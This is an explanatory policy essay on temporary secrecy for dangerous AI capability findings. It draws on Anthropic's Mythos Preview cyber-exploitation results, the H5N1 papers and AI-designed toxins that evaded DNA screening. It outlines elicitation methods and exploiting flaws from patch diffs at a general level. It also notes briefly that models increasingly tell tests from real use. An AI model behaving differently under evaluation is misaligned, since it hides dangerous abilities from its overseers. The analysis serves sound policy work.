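# Time-limited secrecy and compartmentation for newly discovered dangerous AI capabilities

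## What is kept secret, from whom and until when

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing programs that exploit them. The developer may publish the finding at once, or keep it within a small group for a limited time so that the people who maintain the exposed systems can repair them before attackers learn what to look for. People in software security and government have long held information back for fixed terms. Governments also use compartmentation, which means dividing secret information into parts and giving each part its own list of permitted readers.

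On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public, mainly because of the model's skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in every major operating system and web browser. It describes only a handful of the flaws in detail, because over 99% of those found had not yet been patched. Anthropic gave a chosen group access to the model. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The public therefore learned that the capability existed and a good deal about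 its strength, but had no access to the model or to most of its findings.

### Five layers of a finding

"Keeping a capability secret" can mean withholding any of five things, and a developer can release each at a different time.

The first is the fact that the capability exists. This is the least anyone can disclose, but it still helps an attacker somewhat by showing that a search is worth the effort.

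The next item is the capability's strength, meaning the measured results. Anthropic's researchers tested whether two models could turn a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. The test setup lacked the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so the figures compare the two models but do not measure the odds of breaking into a real browser. In a second test, the researchers ran the models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

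Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools and training that brings out what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues published an outline of theirs. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold something interesting. They then assigned each copy of the model a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

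The outputs, here the flaws and exploits themselves, are also kept secret. One flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software cloud providers use to keep customers apart on shared hardware. It had no patch, so Carlini and colleagues did not name the product. Instead, they published a hash commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the hidden document, which anyone can check against the document once it appears. The hash proves little until then, and the researchers conceded that the file behind it could be empty.

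The last layer is the model. Whoever has it can produce fresh outputs at will, and has much less need of the other four.

| Layer | Before 7 April 2026 | On 7 April | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Leaked on 26 March | Announced | Public |
| Strength | Described in general terms in the leaked draft | Test results published | Separate post on exploit-writing, 22 May |
| Elicitation | Inside Anthropic | Published in outline | Tools offered to qualifying security teams, May |
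| Outputs | Some reported privately to maintainers | A few flaws in full, hashes for some others | Published in part |
| Model | With early-access customers | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations | Successor open to three tiers of vetted security professionals, October |

Anthropic did not choose all of these dates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that a draft announcement was in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. A misconfigured publishing system had revealed the model's existence twelve days early, but the other layers stayed secret.

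The later releases, which covered the model's strength, its outputs and the model itself, were deliberate and uneven. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) returned to the skill that had worried them most, combining flaws into complete chains of attack. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 7,349 public findings out of 37,966 by November. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic split the model's successor in two, putting Claude Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards and releasing Claude Mythos 5 at first only to selected partners.

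The first four layers are information and the fifth is a tool, and restrictions on the two fail in different ways. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that defenders have time to act only if malicious actors either do not know that the capability is available or cannot get a system that has it. Leaks, espionage and public demonstrations undo the first condition. The second fails when someone steals the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), when a developer publishes them too early, when a company is careless about which employees may use the model, or when a rival trains an equally good one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up the first condition and relied on the second, which gave defenders time only for as long as nobody outside the group had an equivalent model.

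### The vocabulary of restricted information

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Publishing an accurate account of the flaw in the virtual machine monitor before it is fixed would create one. Correction, the usual remedy for harmful speech, doesn't help because the information is already accurate.

An embargo is an agreement to withhold information until a stated date or event. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that those who find software flaws usually keep them private for 90 days or until a patch is available. It gives the example of wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificates a browser uses to recognise a bank's website. By late May the maintainers had issued a patch, and the technical details were still private.

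An access list names the people or organisations allowed to see a given finding or use a given model. The Glasswing partners formed one.

Companies can arrange embargoes and access lists by contract, but only governments can classify information, which means formally marking it as restricted from disclosure by law or order. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported that, according to a US official, the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. A government can classify the description of such a flaw. An official who then gives it to a newspaper may be prosecuted, while a company's partner who leaked a description shared in confidence would face a claim for breach of contract.

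A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with classified information at a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret in the US. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what their task requires. An engineer who repairs an agency's mail server, for example, would not be allowed to read about flaws in its radar, even with clearance for that level. O'Brien and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI when they proposed a secure and carefully sequenced flow of reports, so that only the people who must act on a capability know about it.

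A compartment makes this rule a standing arrangement. It is a body of information with its own access list, and people who are not on the list cannot see the information even if they have clearance for its level. A defence ministry might put every known flaw in one satellite system into a compartment, and a general with the highest clearance could not read the file unless he was on the list.

### Four settings of a temporary secret

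Temporary secrecy involves four decisions: what to keep secret, who gets access, when the secrecy ends, and who may extend it. It can end on a set date or after a specified event.

For the flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the secret was the technical description and the code that demonstrated it. Anthropic's researchers, the contractors who check reports before they go out, and the software's maintainers had access. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic promised to reveal such details once a fix was in place. Carlini and colleagues added a deadline for disclosure of 90 plus 45 days after the report to the affected party, which matters if the fix never comes. That period starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, not when the model finds it, so a flaw still waiting for human review has no deadline. Anthropic wrote the policy and would decide on any extension beyond it.

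The restriction on the model had looser terms. It would end when Anthropic had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but the company set no date and named no outside body with a say in the matter. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, had not required the restriction. Because the restriction was voluntary, the company could lift or prolong it on its own.

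Secrecy terms can change while they are in force. The Glasswing partners had asked for confidentiality when they joined, but within about a month Anthropic loosened the terms so that they could share what they found, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* recounts. This widened access to the findings but not to the model.

The four settings also help distinguish a temporary secret from three similar arrangements. A trade secret protects its owner's commercial advantage and lasts as long as the owner can keep it. Anthropic has not disclosed the size, architecture or training methods of Mythos 5, and nobody expects it to set a date for doing so. A permanent state secret, such as the design of a nuclear weapon, has defined content and a list of people with access, but the government that holds it has no plan to end the secrecy. In a staged product release,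 a company supplies more customers over time while it tests the product or adds capacity, and it may not be keeping anything secret.

Staged release is the hardest of these to tell apart from the outside. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compared the decision with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, an early text generator. He argued that OpenAI had acted from general caution about a model whose effects it could not foresee, whereas Anthropic could point to specific exploits against nearly all the software in use. That seems right, but Anthropic may also have had other motives. According to the leaked draft that Nolan described, the model was also expensive to run, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that trials with a few early customers were standard practice in the industry. ITPro noted that some observers suspected a degree of marketing. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's motives,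 but they can more easily check whether it has said what would end the restriction and who decides.

### Where findings come from and who sees them first

Most findings of dangerous capabilities come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when the testers try to get its best performance. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. In an uplift trial, testers compare how well people do with and without the model's help at a task such as planning laboratory work with a virus. In red teaming, experts probe a model freely for dangerous behaviour.

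Benchmarks had stopped being informative for Mythos Preview. The model solved most of the problems, and on some known flaws in the Linux kernel it drew on published exploitation guides, so a success might reflect memory more than skill. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has described. Such a test produces working attacks on real systems as well as a score, and somebody must then keep those attacks secret.

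Findings are often less definite than this one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, noted that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Such a finding may contain no recipe that needs hiding. The same report also warns that a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Weak elicitation has a similar effect, since someone with better prompts and tools than the testers used may get more from the model.

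The developer's own staff normally see a finding first. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview led Anthropic to hold its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wide internal use. Employees got an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. A small research team used it for several weeks to look for flaws. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine its cyber abilities, its potential to help with weapons and the risk of losing control of it.

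Industry habit partly determines what happens to the results after that. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposes three tiers for the results of biology-related evaluations: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. A result starts at the restrictive end and moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence about the effects of sharing it more widely.

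The order can also be reversed. O'Brien and colleagues call anyone who discovers a dangerous capability a "finder", and they urge developers to set up a channel for reports from independent researchers. If such a researcher finds the capability in a model already on sale, the developer learns of it second, and the fifth layer is already out. The developer can still restrict or withdraw the model unless it has published the weights, in which case it can withhold only the information.

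## When a temporary secret is justified

A developer that keeps a dangerous finding among a few people leaves everyone else less able to protect themselves. The usual defence is that a short delay helps defenders more than attackers. That argument has five premises:

1. Spreading the finding would help attackers.
2. Defenders can use the delay to reduce the harm.
3. Attackers will not get there first anyway.
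4. The people who must act are on the access list.
5. The secret will end.

If attackers already have the finding, or would gain nothing from it, secrecy only keeps it from defenders. If defenders cannot use the time, secrecy may still postpone the harm, which is worth something, but it will not make the harm any smaller. A permanent secret needs some other justification, because each finished repair reduces the benefit of waiting while outsiders continue to be harmed by not knowing.

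### What attackers would gain

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued ways that true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable team that learns a fission bomb is possible can work out much of how to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent option, even one that is already public. Attackers have far more options than they can explore, so this narrows their search.

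Different parts of an AI finding carry different hazards. Working exploit code is a data hazard, the news that a model can write such code is an idea hazard, and a test score far above the previous model's is mainly an attention hazard. A developer that announces the capability but withholds the code, as Anthropic did in April 2026, reduces the data hazard and accepts the other two.

Sceptics are sometimes right that publication adds little because a competent attacker could assemble most of this from open sources, but each item has to be judged separately. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, described such a test in a Microsoft podcast about research on AI-designed proteins. For each piece of data, she and her colleagues asked what harm they feared from it and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what was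 already available. They published more as a result, since some items added no risk.

Secrecy can also attract the attention it is meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is a reason to withhold details quietly rather than advertise them as too dangerous to show, although quiet secrecy is harder for outsiders to challenge.

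### What defenders could do with the time

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes the best-developed case for delay, while arguing against permanent restriction. It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

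Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever system is best at the moment, and the cost of training the best system keeps rising. A fixed-capability target is a set level of skill, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and the cost of reaching it falls quickly once one developer has done so. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing needed to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

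Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that such a regime would fail and damage freedom.

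The same falling cost supports a delay. Just after a capability appears, only a few organisations can afford it, and restricting it requires little intrusion. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. Defenders can lengthen this buffer by forecasting the capability earlier or by delaying its spread. Her examples of how to use the time, which she offers as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations, include stockpiling protective equipment against an outbreak and helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security.

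Bernardi and colleagues describe that work more generally as societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They trace harm through development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact, and place three kinds of adaptation along the later stages. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, for example, the company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy). Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they worked. Early information helps it identify risks more accurately and leaves more time for the other two tasks.

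Time alone does not guarantee any of this. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades after its harms were widely understood, and Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the adaptation too hard. A developer can partly answer this objection by naming the repair it is waiting for, and who will make it, before it imposes secrecy. If nobody can name one, secrecy will probably do little more than postpone the problem.

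Both arguments give good reasons to withhold a tool, and sometimes its most dangerous outputs, but little reason to hide that the capability exists. Toner defines the buffer as a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and she wants local governments, start-ups and individuals to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which restricts the model, along with efforts to tell the public what advanced systems can do.

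### Who already has it, and who needs it

A discoverer rarely knows whether somebody else has made the same discovery, since the ingredients are often public. If an attacker already has the finding, secrecy leaves the victims uninformed and does not hinder the attacker. An imperfect secret can still be useful if defenders are likely to finish their work before attackers obtain the finding. That likelihood should be judged from measured lags and rediscovery rates where available. Evidence of an attack in progress should normally end the secret, at least for the people under attack.

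The requirement that the right people know is often harder to meet. Bernardi and colleagues hold that adaptation needs shared awareness across government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and often among the public, which is more people than any access list can include. Sometimes, though, a few people can make a repair for everyone else. A browser company, for example, can send a fix to millions of users who never learn what was wrong. But where each hospital or bank has to change its own practices, most won't know to do so if only a short list of people is told.

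Someone also has to decide who counts as an insider. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Jacob Beal, a scientist who worked on screening software for DNA orders, and his collaborators made this decision. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat their experiment within a few hours was already close enough to be included. Excluding such a person would protect nothing and might deprive the group of a useful defender. However, the rule doesn't account for motive, and a person with the necessary skill may not have good intentions.

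### How the secret ends

People who hold secrets often benefit from keeping them. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets brings status, so insiders come to see publication as a threat. At an AI company, secrecy may also protect a commercial lead or prevent embarrassment. Everyone who votes on extending the secrecy may therefore consider the extension prudent.

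The best protection is to decide, before the secret begins, what date or event will end it. Anyone who wants to extend it by a month should have to show that the repairs expected in that month will prevent more harm than continued ignorance will cause. Independent review would help, because a reviewer with no stake in the secret is less likely to extend it out of habit. Disclosure can also happen in stages, with a general warning immediately, the details after a repair, and the most dangerous materials later or only on request.

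### Four kinds of finding

The premises fare differently with different findings.

| Premise | Patchable software flaw | Biological finding with no quick remedy | Elicitation method | Method that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading it helps attackers | Yes, until users install the patch | Yes, if the details are enough to repeat the work | Yes, at once, on models they already hold | It helps rival developers more than attackers |
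| Defenders can use the delay | Yes, by writing a patch | Slowly, through vaccines, drugs and surveillance | Partly, by testing their own systems | No single repair exists |
| Attackers will not get there first | Uncertain | More plausible where the work needs a specialised laboratory | Doubtful, since experiments are cheap | Depends on a few well-funded rivals |
| Those who must act are on the list | Usually, since the maintainers are few | Rarely, since health laboratories worldwide need it | Rarely, since everyone has systems to defend | Rarely, since regulators and outside researchers are off it |
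| The secret will end | When the patch is in use | No obvious event | Only on a date set beforehand | The holder profits from prolonging it |

Temporary secrecy is easiest to justify for a software flaw. With wolfSSL, the patch came out before the details did. The case for secrecy weakens when a model finds flaws faster than people can patch them. Most of the Glasswing findings were still unpublished after seven months. A patch can't end the secret until someone has time to write it, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

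### The H5N1 papers

The argument for delay had an earlier test in biology, where the people responsible adopted it and then abandoned it within months. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus University in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu, one to *Science* and the other to *Nature*. Both had made strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in humans. H5N1 seldom infected people, but about 59% of those with known infections died.

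CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reports that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed on the advice in December. The advice was not binding, so the authors and editors had the final say. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

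Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared bioterrorism, but also that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely. Information can therefore do harm even when the people using it mean well.

The board's chair, Paul Keim, did not expect the details to stay secret permanently. "This is not censorship, this is a request to postpone," he said. He told CIDRAP News that the details of nuclear bombs had also become public, and he hoped the delay would give work on vaccines and drugs a head start.

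The plan to withhold parts of the H5N1 papers needed a list of people who could still see them. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals had agreed in principle to remove those parts if the US government developed a mechanism for sharing them. The journals held the papers in the meantime, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a meeting where the two researchers presented unpublished data, and they then revised their manuscripts.

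The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). As a general test, the board would restrict research only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant near-term risk to the public, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it.

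The two sides disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met that test. The majority thought the revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term. They expected it to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and worried that withholding it would damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters believed the data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time. On 19 April 2012, Collins announced that he and the Health Secretary accepted the majority's advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). The Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work.

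The official request to withhold had lasted about four months. The majority did not cite a newly ready vaccine or drug among its reasons for lifting it. The delay was useful because it gave people time to argue, examine new evidence and clarify the papers, but it did not give defenders the head start Keim had hoped for. There was no access list either. Both sides of the board still saw a critical need for a controlled way to share sensitive research, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

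### Altered toxins and DNA screening

A group led by Microsoft built such a mechanism more than a decade later. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, also of Microsoft, used open-source AI tools to design altered versions of a known toxin, and nearly all of them passed the screening. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) notes that nobody made the altered proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

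A US biosecurity official who saw the first paper advised the team not to distribute it. The researchers worked privately with DNA suppliers, makers of screening software, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Wittmann recalled in the Microsoft podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work on testing methods and patches, with public disclosure only after suppliers had widely adopted the protections. This part of the episode was handled much like a software flaw. A trade group of DNA suppliers had only about 40 members, so a short access list could cover much of the industry.

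Deciding what to publish took far longer. Wittmann estimated that it took a year and a half to nearly two years. Experts gave the team contradictory advice during that time. Some thought nobody should ever share such information, while others thought defences were impossible without sharing it. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. The published version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025 with much more detail than a preprint from December 2024.

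The public paper nonetheless omits three sets of material: the altered sequences, the same sequences with their screening results, and the code. IBBIS holds them. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

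The scheme provides what the flu board lacked, but its last premise is weak because IBBIS can lift the restrictions "when risks subside", with no set date, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the programme permanently. Although the vulnerability was a temporary secret, the remaining materials are under something closer to permanent controlled access, which has to be justified by how few legitimate researchers it obstructs.

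A later finding of this sort might have no quick remedy. Alexanian expects AI tools to design proteins that look less and less like natural ones. Wittmann said screening software would have to predict what these unfamiliar proteins do. Until someone solved that problem, there would be no patch after which the secret could be released. Unlike software, a protein design harms nobody until someone makes the protein, so suppliers can still check their customers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends tiered access to the most powerful biological AI models. Such a rule restricts the tool rather than the finding, and it comes too late for tools that are already open source.

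### Elicitation methods and faster AI research

The same difficulty is greater with an elicitation method. Toner worries about a new technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. Once attackers have downloaded the weights, only the technique can still be withheld, and publishing it would help them immediately. But the technique would be hard to keep secret, because an effective method can be simple. Anthropic's search for software flaws started from a one-paragraph prompt, and anyone with a capable model can experiment with prompts and tools.

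Defenders could use the method to test their own systems, but secrecy would keep it from most of them. A short delay with a fixed end date seems defensible here, with the maintainers of the most widely used software getting the method first. Everyone else could get a warning that existing models are more dangerous than they appeared. The warning would give attackers a hint, but without it most organisations would have no reason to hurry.

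A method that speeds up AI research fits the argument worst. It gives an attacker no weapon and would mainly benefit rival developers. Bostrom's closest category is a development hazard, a risk from growing capability in general rather than from any particular enemy. Toner excludes frontier systems from her argument about falling costs and is more optimistic about controls on them. Relatively few organisations can assemble the computing power to train the largest models, so a restriction might last longer than one aimed at terrorists.

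Secrecy also works differently when the holder keeps using the secret. A software maintainer who learns of a flaw repairs it, but a developer with a faster way to do AI research can use it to build stronger models and widen its lead. Bostrom's discussion of military technology suggests this might backfire, because a larger lead may leak faster, and if a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations sooner may just speed up both sides. The arrangement would also look much like an ordinary trade secret to outsiders. For the delay to protect anyone, the developer would have to limit its own use of the method and tell regulators and outside safety researchers that it exists.

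## How long a dangerous finding can stay secret

If a developer promises to publish a finding in 90 days, the finding will stay secret for at most that long, but it can get out sooner. Outsiders may find the same thing independently (rediscovery), steal it, or infer it from hints, such as a software patch or a sudden silence among researchers. Someone on the access list may also leak it, deliberately or by accident.

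The holder of a secret finding notices only some leaks, thefts and rediscoveries. Reporters wrote about Anthropic's leaked draft in March 2026, so the company knew about that leak. A thief, or an attacker who has rediscovered a flaw, will usually keep quiet, so defenders may keep working at their original pace after attackers have what they need. Counts of known cases therefore probably understate how many secrets have ended.

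### Inference from hints

Outsiders can learn that a secret exists from very little evidence. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did so during the Second World War, when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. Something similar happened after Anthropic found a new way to attack lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers in the field learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November 2026.

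Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that *Nature* then ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and that a website appeared listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, rumours built for two weeks and included false claims that someone had broken RSA, an encryption method used across the internet. Anthropic published on 30 November, and the attack turned out to need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

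Word of the finding got out soon after the workshop, but the details stayed secret until Anthropic published, and many of the rumours about them were badly wrong. One cryptographer who had seen the result said publicly that it did not concern RSA. A correction like that calms people down but also confirms that there is a result to look for.

A more serious disclosure followed within days. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, but said that the weaknesses lay in the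 underlying mathematics and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Users needed this information to choose a replacement, but other codebreakers can also use it to work out roughly where to look.

A software patch is a much more precise hint, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security patches, the model built eight working exploits on its own. On 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Attackers don't need a restricted model to do this. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working exploits for six Firefox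 releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A flaw of this kind effectively stops being secret when its fix becomes visible, even if the finder withholds the technical description for longer.

### A constant rate of ending

The simplest mathematical model treats a secret like a radioactive atom. Suppose it has the same chance of ending in every short interval, however old it is. If r is that rate per year and t is the time in years, the probability that the secret survives to time t is

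P(t) = exp(−rt)

The half-life, the time after which half of such secrets have ended, is often easier to think about than the rate. It is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 divided by the rate.

| Assumed half-life | Survive 30 days | Survive 90 days | Survive 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 94% | 84% | 71% |
| Four months | 84% | 60% | 36% |

Both half-lives are assumptions used to illustrate the formula. Nobody has measured the half-life of a dangerous AI finding, though a Pentagon panel chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz suggested in 1970 that rivals might learn a technical secret in as little as a year. The result depends only on the ratio of the delay to the half-life, so a 30-day delay with a four-month half-life and a 90-day delay with a one-year half-life both give 84%.

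A developer can also use the formula to calculate how long it can wait for a chosen probability that the secret will last. For a 90% chance, it can wait about 55 days if the half-life is one year, but only about 18 days if the half-life is four months.

If rediscovery, theft, leaks and inference are independent, their rates add. For example, if rediscovery alone would give a secret finding a half-life of one year, and leaks alone would do the same, the two together would give it a half-life of six months. Perfect internal security would only raise the half-life back to one year, because a developer can't stop other people from looking for the same finding. The leak rate also presumably rises as more people are given access.

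Developers often hold many findings at once, in which case the formula gives the share they should expect outsiders to obtain. Out of 1,000 software flaws with a half-life of one year, outsiders would obtain about 157 within 90 days. The developer can't know which ones, so it makes sense to repair the most dangerous first. This calculation assumes that the flaws become known one at a time, but a thief who copied the whole database would obtain all 1,000 at once.

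The model's weak point is its constant rate, which implies that a year-old secret is as likely to survive the next month as a new one. Outsiders tend to find the easy flaws first, so those that remain may be harder than average to find and last longer. But search tools improve, and a flaw that was too hard for anyone to find last year may be easy to find now. In AI, these tools have been improving so fast that the second effect probably matters more.

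### A predictable date

The lag model starts from that improvement. Rivals cannot repeat a finding until they have an AI model about as capable as the one that produced it, and soon after that, many of them can. The chance that the finding is still secret stays close to 100% until rivals catch up, then drops steeply.

The two models can lead to very different advice. If the half-life in one and the lag in the other are both four months, the chance that a finding is still secret after 90 days is 60% under the constant-rate model and nearly 100% under the lag model. After 150 days, the chances are 43% and nearly zero.

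Under a constant rate, every extra week of secrecy carries about the same risk, so the holder has to keep asking whether that week's repairs justify it. Under a lag, the holder has something closer to a deadline. Until then, extending secrecy adds little risk that the finding will get out, although people outside the group still cannot protect themselves. Extending it past the deadline gains almost nothing and keeps those people ignorant of something attackers can already do. Since nobody knows the exact date, a careful developer would plan around the early end of the plausible range.

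### How far behind open models are

The best available measurements of this lag compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and the developer can't withdraw after release.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares AI models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

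The estimated gap depends heavily on the definition of "not significantly better". Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. They add that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

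A general index may be a poor measure of hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested separately in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

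AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so they may lag by somewhat less than the figures suggest. More importantly for a finding like Anthropic's, AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the jump in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

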